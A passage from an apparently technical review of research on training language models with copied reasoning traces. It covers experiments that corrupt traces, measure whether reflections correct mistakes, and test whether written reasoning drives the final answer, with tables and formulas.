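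In the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6, replacing half the digits at random might turn "25 + 16 = 41" into "75 + 13 = 48". Shuffling the steps might put "Wait, 12 is a multiple of both, so I counted it twice" at the start, before there is any count to correct. Insertion replaces some steps with ones from other problems, so a remark about a triangle might follow "25 + 16 = 41". Full deletion removes the deliberation and leaves only the solution that follows it.

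The table gives the results in per cent. The average covers MATH-500, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023, another American school competition. Intact traces raised this average by 9.6 points, and the last column shows how much of that gain remained when the traces were damaged.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 16.7 | 56.7 | – |
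| intact | 40.0 | 66.3 | 100% |
| wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 | 67% |
| 50% of digits random | 36.7 | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 | 55% |
| all digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 | none |
| all cue words removed | 33.3 | 63.0 | 66% |
| all steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 | none |
| all steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 | none |
| all steps from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 | none |

Randomising half the digits in the training traces lowered the student's AIME score by 3.3 points, or one problem. Shuffling the steps lowered it by 16.7 points, deleting steps by 26.7 and inserting steps by 30.0. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace is critical and that the content of its steps has little effect.

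The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is too strong because the starting model was already good. Wrong answers reduced the score by 3.2 points, a third of what training had added. The effect also depends on how much of the trace is corrupted. Students trained with a third of the steps shuffled, deleted or replaced averaged 62.3% to 63.7%, about the same as those trained on wrong answers, while randomising every digit ruined the student. There is no common scale for comparing corruption of half the digits with corruption of all the steps. The smaller differences are also noisy, since removing 20% of the cue words appeared to do more harm than removing 50%.

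Students can learn to produce long text that looks reflective without scoring any better. After training on shuffled traces, over 92% of responses opened with a cue word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on traces with inserted steps wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". A student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used 45 times as many cue words as the starting model and wrote nine times as much text, but its average score was lower.

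Deletion is the hardest of the three structural tests to interpret because it also shortens the traces. Even without deletion, training on ordinary short solutions lowered the MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. Insertion and shuffling don't have this problem because they leave the traces about as long as before.

### Wrong answers and familiar problems

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, examined wrong answers on a larger scale. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off, attempted each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times, producing 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The researchers trained four student models separately on each group and averaged the results over 16 answers per test problem.

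Across five mathematics benchmarks, training on wrong answers kept 94.7% of the improvement that came from training on right ones. The student Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with right answers and to 43.2% with wrong ones. The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which rose from 17.5% to 29.2% with right answers and to 26.7% with wrong ones. These traces averaged 1,337 tokens, short by o1's standards. When the teacher's reasoning mode was turned on, which produces much longer traces, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.5% with right answers and 44.4% with wrong ones.

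Yu and colleagues also tested students on the same problems they had trained on. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these problems. It solved 34.6% after training only on wrong answers to them, and 36.4% after training on right answers. A student that had only memorised the wrong answers would have got worse.

New knowledge of mathematics doesn't seem to be necessary either. When the group trained two larger students only on problems that each could already solve at least seven times out of eight (444 problems for one and 643 for the other), the students improved about as much as they did from 3,000 randomly chosen problems. Training on traces from 500 problems also worked about as well as training on roughly the same number of traces from 16,000 problems. The Berkeley group's results also suggest that new knowledge isn't needed, since a fine-tuning method that updates less than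 5% of the parameters worked about as well as updating all of them.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data, run by the project behind the OpenThinker models. For each variation, the project generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. It tried many ways of verifying answers and removing bad ones, but none gave a significant improvement. This fits s1's success with partly wrong solutions.

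Correctness may still matter despite this result, for two reasons. The traces with wrong answers come disproportionately from hard problems, which may be more useful to train on. Many of the wrong traces are also almost right, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a problem that multiplies the fractions 8/4, 12/8 and so on up to 2008/2004. The faulty trace correctly cancels nearly everything, but it numbers the terms from 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. A student can learn a good method from that trace. The experiment provides little evidence about traces whose argument makes no sense.

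Yu and colleagues explain their results with a "Behavioral Hypothesis", which holds that students mainly learn how to organise knowledge they already have. Their experiments make the alternatives less likely, but none of them disrupts the organisation of the traces. The Berkeley group's experiments, which shuffled and inserted steps, are still the best evidence of what that disruption does.

A comparison of two loss functions hints at where in a trace this organisation is learned. The standard SFT loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for it, but some recent work uses $-p$ instead. The gradients, which determine how training changes the model, are related by

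$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p).$$

The standard loss thus gives a token with a probability of 0.05 20 times as much weight as the alternative does, but gives a token with a probability of 0.9 only 1.1 times as much. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the alternative was 14.6 points better on simple solutions averaging 426 tokens but 5.1 points worse on traces averaging 9,062 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score on long traces dropped from 46.4% to 17.0%, and the average answer grew from about 14,000 tokens to 29,000.

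Yu and colleagues suggest that long traces contain many hard-to-predict tokens where the reasoning changes direction or stops, and that the alternative loss teaches these tokens poorly. That would explain why Qwen2.5-7B kept writing, and it fits Llama too. But the two Qwen3 students in the comparison wrote less under the alternative loss, so failure to stop can't be the whole explanation.

### Are the cue words needed?

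Removing words such as "Wait" left two-thirds of the gain intact in the Berkeley tests, which suggests that students don't learn mainly from those words. In *The Molecular Structure of Thought*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) altered traces from QwQ in two ways. They replaced each cue word with one of four alternatives in one version, and removed the cue words but kept the course of the reasoning in another. They report that students learned faster with the original words, but reached comparable accuracy without them after enough training.

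The main text shows this result as curves for training sets of 1,000 to 20,000 traces, and the caption mentions only replacement with synonyms. So the evidence about replacement is easier to assess than the evidence about removal. One plausible reason for the faster learning is that a regular "Wait" makes a change of direction easier to predict, but the experiment did not test this.

Chen, Du and colleagues also analysed a student trained on R1's traces by breaking its internal activity down into recurring features. Many of the features most active during reasoning responded to connecting words such as "Maybe", "But" and "Alternatively". They interpret these as features for revising ideas and choosing between approaches, although features that merely recognise the words would look much the same.

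Their most useful experiment added structure instead of damaging it. They sorted the steps of strong models' traces into four types (routine operations, deep reasoning, reflection and exploration) and measured how often each type followed each of the others. They then had an ordinary instruction-following model write new traces with the same pattern of steps. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed after training on 20,000 traces, with the pattern taken from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

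| Training traces | Average of six tests | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 25.3 | 1.0 |
| ordinary model, no pattern | 27.8 | 1.0 |
| ordinary model, gpt-oss pattern | 32.4 | 1.0 |
| copied from gpt-oss | 39.3 | 7.7 |

The pattern alone produced about half the gain of real copied traces, and none of the gain on the hardest exam. Student models evidently learn something from real traces beyond a typical sequence of step types. They may learn how each step relates to the particular steps before it, or they may learn better mathematics.

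Training on summaries is the opposite test, because summaries keep the main facts but omit much of the reasoning that connects them. Chen, Du and colleagues found that training on summarised traces lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 39.6% to 37.2% with gpt-oss summaries and to 36.8% with QwQ summaries. The paper's results for a Llama student are probably a copying error, because those rows are identical to the rows for a different experiment.

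### Traces from the wrong maze

All these students had the advantage of pretraining on vast amounts of text before they were trained on copied traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from scratch. Their results challenge the idea that a trace has to make sense.

The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and their task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

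$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Each line of a trace records a cell and its two costs, so a program can check whether the whole search is valid. Natural-language traces don't allow such an exact check.

Some models trained only on mazes and their correct paths, while others also trained on the A* trace for each maze. A third group trained on swapped traces, in which each maze came with the trace of an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path. The researchers later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, using A* traces written in English. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved by models trained on one type of loop-free maze.

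| Model | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from scratch | same type as training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| from scratch | long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| from scratch | cave-like, with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | same type as training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | cave-like, with loops | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

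Models trained from scratch did as well with traces from the wrong maze as with traces from the right one. With a second set of training mazes, which could contain loops, the models trained on swapped traces did much better, scoring 89.1% on mazes of the same type, versus 56.2% for those trained on matching traces. That advantage persisted when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting values. None of the models trained on swapped traces ever wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given.

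Models trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces solved fewer mazes than models trained on only one kind. On a smaller dataset, models solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of the mazes when a quarter, half and three-quarters of their training traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of traces matters more than their correctness.

Even the models trained on correct traces imitated the search imperfectly. On the mazes with loops, only 81.1% of their correct paths came after a valid trace. RL then raised their accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered that share to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, so it did not penalize invalid traces.

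Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw on these results in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* to argue more generally that a trace can help a model without meaning anything to a human reader, and that the appearance of reasoning leads people to trust wrong answers. They accept that some passages may be interpretable, but say users can't rely on this. They also cite their group's tests on pretrained Llama and Qwen models, which answered questions better after training on incorrect traces than after training on correct ones. In a related study, R1's traces produced the most accurate student models, but people rated those traces the least interpretable.

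The maze results may not fully apply to large pretrained models. They show that a trace can help even when, like a swapped trace, it carries no information about the problem it is paired with. But a swapped trace still contains a lot of information about mazes in general, such as which cells are neighbours and how distances work. A model trained from scratch has to learn this, and it can do so from A* traces. Qwen3-8B had already learned how grids work, which may be why swapped traces did not help it.

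Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with their main finding, since the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained one, which solved only 1.3% of the standard mazes. However, the fairer comparison is with a model trained on paths alone. The swapped-trace model did worse than that model on four of the five maze types, though not always by much, and both solved under 1% of the fifth type. Training on correct traces gave better results than training on swapped ones for all five types, with a difference of 22.7 points on mazes with long corridors.

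The position paper also cites the Berkeley damage tests, but only for the supporting result that wrong numbers in traces do students limited harm. In the same tests, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on traces containing steps from other problems did worse than it had without that training. This damage is more severe than swapping because it mixes fragments of many traces, whereas each swapped maze trace is coherent throughout. A direct comparison would require training a pretrained model on whole o1-style traces swapped between problems, which neither group did. For now, the evidence from pretrained models is that incoherent traces do much more harm than errors within a trace.

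### Which sentences come from the teacher?

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, leave the training data alone and examine what the student writes on new problems. For each sentence, they compute how probable it was under three models: the teacher, the student before training, and the student after training. Long sentences would always have tiny probabilities, so the researchers use the geometric mean over a sentence's $m$ tokens:

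$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p_k\right).$$

A sentence counts as shared if its values under the teacher, the original student and the trained student are all close. If the teacher's value is clearly higher than the original student's, it is a teacher sentence, and if it is clearly lower, a student sentence. The remaining sentences are called boosted because they have similar values under the teacher and the original student, but training changed their probability, usually upwards. For example, a sentence with a value of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.2 under the original student is a teacher sentence, while one with 0.3 under both and 0.7 after training is boosted.

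The group applied this to two of DeepSeek's distilled models and a later version of LIMO, on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up over 70% of the output. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analyse the question and plan. Much of the rest was text the original student could already have written, but which training made more likely.

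In the two DeepSeek models, correct responses contained more teacher sentences than incorrect ones, and incorrect responses contained more boosted sentences. Difficulty could explain this correlation, since on an easy problem a student may both follow the teacher more closely and get the answer right. Liu and colleagues also used the measure to choose training data. Where a question had several responses from the same teacher, they kept the one with the most teacher sentences. Across four combinations of teacher and student, this raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice. In one of these combinations, it also worked better than keeping the longest response, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

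The method identifies where a sentence probably came from, but not what made it useful. It classifies a stock opening phrase that only the teacher would use as a teacher sentence, just as it does a clever plan.

### What "structure" means here

These papers use the word "structure" for different things. The Berkeley group means the order and continuity of the steps. Chen, Du and colleagues mean how often one type of step follows another, and the consistency that helped the maze models is a still looser sense of the word. The evidence from pretrained students best fits a definition close to the Berkeley group's, in which **structure** is how the steps of a trace depend on one another, meaning which earlier step each one continues, checks or replaces. The invented trace keeps its structure if 16 becomes 13 or "Wait" becomes "Hold on", but loses it if the correction comes before the count.

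By this definition, imitation mostly teaches a pretrained student to produce connected deliberation and to fill it with knowledge it already has. Cue words help the student learn this pattern but can't replace the pattern itself. Accurate content adds a smaller benefit, which varies between experiments.

A student can learn where to place a check without learning how to check accurately. When half the digits in the training traces were random, the traces must have contained many checks that passed clearly wrong sums. A student could hardly learn accurate checking from those examples, yet it scored nearly as well as one trained on intact traces. Either its checks contributed little to its score, or it had learned to check in pre-training and the traces only prompted it to use that ability. The damage tests can't show which explanation is right, because they compare final scores and don't count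 how many wrong candidate answers the students corrected.

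## Do reflections correct mistakes?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted the corrective reflections in traces from eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, some trained mainly by RL and others by distillation. Each model generated 3,427 traces on five mathematics tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH-500).

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace and listed the lines that gave an answer to the question, right or wrong. A program then compared these candidate answers with the correct one. The text between one candidate answer and the next counted as a reflection. Four people checked 426 of the listed candidates, from 100 traces, and accepted 94%. This check could not reveal candidates that the model had missed.

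### After the first answer

Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and that for most models fewer than 2% corrected a mistake. This pattern held for all eight models and on all five tests. They report that the text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, although their detailed token counts give averages of 15% to 41%. This extra text raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

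The 2% figure makes reflection look less effective than it is. Reflection can't correct an answer that is already right, and most first answers were right. The method also counts restatements as reflections. In the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6, the model answers 41, then 33, then 33 again as its final answer, so one of its two reflections is corrective. If the model had repeated 33 five more times, only one in seven would have been corrective, even though the model had fixed its only mistake.

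A more useful measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs. Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are right and 83 of the final answers are right. The gain is only 3 points, but there were only 20 wrong answers to repair, so reflection repaired 15% of them. In general, with accuracies in per cent, the share is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{final}} - A_{\text{first}}}{100 - A_{\text{first}}}.$$

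This is a net figure. Five repaired answers and two spoiled ones would give the same 15%.

The table applies the formula to one of the eight models, Qwen3-8B. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers stopped the model at its first candidate answer. All figures are percentages.

| Test | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) | Right when stopped at first answer |
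|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2 | 77.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9 | 65.0 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14 | 90.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28 | 76.9 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 | 80.9 |

The other seven models also repaired more on easy tests. Across all eight, the net share repaired ranged from 30% to 67% on MATH-500 and from 2% to 10% on AIME 2025. Reflection after an answer therefore fixes a fair number of mistakes on problems that are easy for the model, but few on hard ones.

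The high figures for MATH-500 may be inflated. Only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on that test were wrong, and about 6% of the candidates in the human check were extraction errors. If gpt-oss-120b extracted an intermediate value as an answer, the trace would seem to contain a wrong first answer and then a correction.

The stopping experiment gives some support to this suspicion. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them. When the detector found the first one, the software ended the trace and Qwen3-8B gave its final answer. Stopped this way, Qwen3-8B scored 94.4% on MATH-500, higher than the 92.2% measured for its first answers. Either some of those first answers were not really answers, or the detector missed some and let the model continue.

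On AIME 2025, stopping at the first answer lowered the score by 5.8 points. That is twice the 2.9 points that reflection had added in the full traces, so losing reflection can't easily explain the whole drop. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had an answer. Averaged over the five tests, stopping early cut token use by 29.9% and lowered scores by 3.8 points. The group then added a second small model, which predicted from the question alone whether to allow up to three candidate answers. With this addition, scores fell by only 2.9 points, but the token savings shrank to 24.5%.

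Kang and colleagues also conclude that models reflect more on easier problems, which would mean that they reflect more where they need it less. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025. But it wrote more tokens after its first answer on AIME 2025 (3,705) than on MATH-500 (2,345).

The study's main limitation is that it counts everything before the first candidate answer as part of the "first try". On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before that point, which is long enough to include mistakes and corrections. If the invented trace had mentioned the double counting just before adding 25 and 16, instead of just after, the study would have recorded a right first answer and no correction. The results are good evidence about checks that follow a candidate answer, but they don't show how much a model corrects before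 reaching one.

### Training on reflections and corrections

Student models improve when they train on traces full of confirmatory reflections, so Kang and colleagues tested what the reflections contribute. They chose traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace after each of its first six candidate answers in turn, and had the teacher write a final answer from there. Each of the six training sets had 28 million tokens, so the set with one candidate answer per trace covered 6,754 problems, while the set with six covered only 3,405.

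With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, students trained on six candidate answers scored an average of 4.05 points higher than students trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. The students trained on six answers also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. With R1 as the teacher, the gain was 3.8 points, with 2.65 points from better first answers and 1.15 from later corrections.

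Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose the student to several ways of solving a problem. That would explain the better first answers, but they did not test it. The experiment also gave students little chance to learn to correct mistakes. According to the paper, the traces in all six sets reached correct solutions, so the answer must have been right wherever a trace was cut off.

A second experiment did include corrections. For each of about 6,000 problems, the group had two Qwen3-8B traces: one with at least one corrective reflection, and one whose reflections only confirmed right answers. It trained student models on five mixtures of the two kinds, three of which appear in the table. The correction rate is the chance that the next candidate answer is right when the current one is wrong. All figures are in per cent.

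| Corrective traces in training | Llama-3.1-8B: correction rate | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: correction rate | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 44.1 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 43.1 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 26.6 | 3.6 | 44.1 |

Student models trained on thousands of successful corrections were no better at correcting mistakes than those trained on none. One would expect this from the SFT loss, which weights every token equally. Models of this size may also not know enough mathematics to correct more of their mistakes.

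RL rewards correct final answers, so it could improve a model's ability to correct its mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RL. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from later reflection, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3. Here too, some of the gains from better first answers may come from the models learning to correct mistakes before they gave any answer.

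### Changes of approach

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also cover what happens before the first answer. They trained three ordinary models with RL, the main one with 1.5 billion parameters, and collected more than a million traces at different stages of training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of a crowded grid. They counted a trace as containing a change of approach if it had a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its plan.

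Only 6.3% of traces contained such a change, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 14.4% of traces with a change and 32.7% of traces without one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 28.2% and 66.1%.

The gap doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because a model may be more likely to change approach when the problem is hard or its attempt is going badly. Adjusting for differences between problems shrank the smallest model's gap from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap could come from attempts that were already failing when the model changed approach.

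The overall comparison for the smallest model is even less informative. Across the three tasks, the model was right in 2.6% of traces with a change and 16.4% of traces without one, but about 83% of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved either way.

The method also partly explains the low frequency. GPT-4o saw only the first 4,096 characters of each trace (roughly 1,000 tokens). This matters little for models that write short traces, but it leaves out most of what a model like R1 writes. The study found changes of approach in about 5% of R1's MATH-500 traces. It also put R1's accuracy at about 54%, while Kang and colleagues measured a later version of R1 at 98.4%. Such a low score suggests a problem with the length limit, the prompt or the grading, so the R1 results deserve little weight.

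d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then prompted the models to reconsider. After a normal attempt, they ran the problem again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt was right in 50,574 cases where the first had been wrong, and wrong in 23,500 cases where the first had been right. Simply repeating the attempt would have produced changes in both directions, but on average they would have cancelled out. The added sentence therefore did help, although at the cost of a second attempt.

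The benefit varied by task and model. On crosswords, the changes nearly cancelled out, with 5,380 in one direction and 5,004 in the other. On MATH-500, the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.0 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.2 points.

The researchers also asked whether reconsidering helps more when a model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty as the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

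$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

which is zero when the model is sure of the next token and highest when every token is equally likely. For the smallest model, the prompt helped most on problems where entropy was high. In a follow-up on MATH-500 with three different wordings, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, after allowing for whether the first was right. Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear relationship, and for Llama-3.1-8B it ran the other way. Spontaneous changes of approach did not become reliably helpful at high entropy even in the smallest model.

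### Later solutions and false corrections

Some traces solve the whole problem again after reaching a first solution. In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution in a trace with the later ones and concluded that the first is usually the best. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, among cases where at least one solution was wrong, the later solutions corrected a wrong answer in 5.4% and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 15.5%. Both were wrong in the other 79.1%. Four other models showed a similar pattern, which was even more one-sided on GPQA Diamond.

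These percentages exaggerate the risk of continuing because they leave out every case in which the model stayed right. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B scored 61.1% on AIME 2025. If the later solutions determined the final answer, about 6 of every 100 traces went from right to wrong and about 2 went from wrong to right.

That would still be a net loss of about 4 points, whereas Kang and colleagues found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same exam. Both studies found that the model corrected few of its wrong answers (about 6% in one and a net 9% in the other), but they differ on how many right answers it spoiled. This may be because a candidate answer can be a single line, while a later solution is a whole new attempt. A model may be more likely to start a new attempt when it is already uncertain of its answer, which would make Jiang and colleagues' sample harder. The evidence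 doesn't yet show whether reflection after an answer helps slightly or does harm on hard problems.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how Qwen3-8B responds to a warning. They chose errors from the first fifth of its traces and, at various later points, inserted prompts that signalled the error. During the first solution, the model made a true correction in 67.1% of cases and a false correction in 32.4%, changing the wording but continuing to rely on the error. During later solutions, false corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving about 5% for true corrections.

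The warnings during later solutions also came much longer after the error, when the model had written more text that depended on it. This could explain the drop without any special weakness in later solutions. The group's analysis of how errors spread is consistent with this explanation. The researchers linked each error in a trace to the earlier one that had probably caused it, forming trees of errors. New errors appeared much more slowly when the researchers corrected the original error, but correcting an error late in a tree did not stop the original from producing new ones. However, the researchers relied on language models to find the errors, and DeltaBench showed that this method is unreliable for long traces.

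### Recognising one's own errors

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it never re-examines what it wrote. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, which the model then continues. For instance, a model may correct a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, yet leave the same statement uncorrected in its own response.

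Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in own response})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of the same errors in its own response has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

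Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On school mathematics problems with inserted errors, the share of correct final answers rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% the models reached when the error was the user's. So these models could correct many errors that they normally left uncorrected. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one. Budget forcing, which adds the same word whether or not the model is wrong, raised s1's AIME score by only two problems.

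Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training on reasoning traces can produce much of this difference. On the same school problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from 1.9% of the errors in its own response, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, recovered from 59.9%. Tsui then fine-tuned the Instruct model on 5,306 traces, over 98% of them from outside mathematics, and its recovery rate rose to 36.3%. The model can't have learned much mathematics from these traces, so it probably learned to recheck its work.

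This result seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that their student models did not learn to correct more mistakes. But all of those students trained on traces full of re-examination, and only the share of successful corrections varied. The errors also differ. An inserted error is often one the model would not have made, so the model may well know the right answer. Its natural errors are harder for it to fix. When Tsui took errors that three ordinary models had made and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model can apparently learn to re-examine its work through imitation without gaining the knowledge to see what is wrong.

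*RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on its own naturally occurring errors. The benchmark has 1,737 logic puzzles from mock exams for Indian government jobs. When QwQ-32B judged faulty reasoning it had written earlier, it identified the reasoning as faulty in 17.3% of cases, accepted it in 67.7%, and ran out of tokens in the rest. When it judged faulty reasoning by R1, it identified 44.1% as faulty. When it rejudged the R1 traces it had wrongly accepted, it changed its verdict in only 4.4% of cases.

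QwQ-32B found 17.3% of its own errors and 44.1% of R1's. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards the model's own work, but the two sets of puzzles were not equally hard for QwQ-32B. It had failed every puzzle in its own set but could probably solve some that R1 had failed, which would help it find more of R1's errors even without bias. All the reasoning in the test was faulty, so the results also don't show how often QwQ-32B would reject sound reasoning. Still, the low rate for its own work is discouraging for reflection, which depends on a model finding its own errors.

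### When should reflection help?

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, use a mathematical model in which a solution is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, with at most $W$ options at each. If the chance of choosing a right step is at most $p$, the chance of a fully right solution is at most $p^n$. With $p = 0.8$ and 20 steps, that is about 1.2%, so a model would need about 87 independent attempts on average. With 40 steps, it would need about 7,500.

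In this formal model of reflection, each failed attempt stays in the trace, and the language model marks one of its steps as wrong. The mark lowers the step's score by $\eta$, which multiplies its probability relative to the alternatives by $e^{-\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1, three marks reduce this relative probability to about 5% of its original value. Marking the earliest wrong step helps more than marking the last step, because it makes every solution that starts the same way less likely, rather than just one ending.

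Suppose the model finds the earliest wrong step with a probability of at least $p_r$, once $m$ failed attempts have included it. Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed is then at most about

$$nW\left(m + \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\eta\,p_r}\right) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p_r^{2}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest probability the model initially gives a correct next step, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of failure. The formula omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Since $n$ is no longer an exponent, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles this limit, whereas it squares the number of independent attempts needed. The probability $p_r$ doesn't have to be high, but a low value makes the search longer.

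If the model marks only late steps, the advantage disappears. Suppose it marks nothing in the first half of a solution until it has ruled out every wrong step in the second half, and each wrong path keeps branching. Its chance of choosing a right first step then stays the same for $2^{n/2}$ attempts, which is over a million for 40 steps. In the invented trace, the earliest error is the decision to add 25 and 16 without subtracting the overlap. The remark that 12 is a multiple of both numbers identifies that error, but repeatedly checking that 25 + 16 is 41 would not.

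According to the theory, if the model sometimes marks a right step as wrong, the number of attempts grows only in proportion to these false alarms, whereas raising the probability of a wrong step always makes a right solution less likely. A reflection that endorses a wrong answer may have a similar effect to the second error, which would make it worse than no reflection.

Real models don't fully meet the theory's conditions. The theory assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has marked as wrong, but Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models return to such steps and get caught in loops, and that this behavior accounts for many failed traces. In a simple test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct often found exactly where a single error had been inserted in arithmetic and equation solving. That task is much easier than finding the first mistake in thousands of tokens of the model's own reasoning.

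The group also examined R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2025. It cut the model's traces about every 1,000 tokens and measured how often the model reached the right answer when continuing from each cut. In successful traces, most self-corrections barely changed the chance of success, some lowered it, and a few raised it sharply. Those few could matter a great deal, but the measurements can't show that they caused the rises, because the chance had to rise somewhere in traces that ended in success.

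## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A reflection can be correct and well placed and still have no effect on the answer. As a language model reads and writes, it computes numbers, called activations, that determine its next token. These may already favor one answer before the written reasoning begins, in which case the reasoning does not produce the answer. Or the answer may depend on what the model has written, so that changing a line would change the answer, though the text can look the same either way.

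Researchers can tell them apart by altering a line instead of removing it. For example, they could change "41 − 8 = 33" to "41 − 8 = 35" in the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6. A model that relies on this line will probably answer 35, while one that still answers 33 must have got it from elsewhere, such as the earlier lines or its own activations.

### The True Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test every sentence of a trace this way. Their True Thinking Score takes four steps to compute:

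1. Record the answer that the model gives after its full trace. This is the reference answer, whether or not it is right.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives to the reference answer.
3. Shift the numbers in the sentence at random by 1 to 3, up or down, and measure the probability again. If the sentence has no numbers, delete it instead.
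4. Shift the numbers in all the earlier sentences as well, and repeat both measurements.

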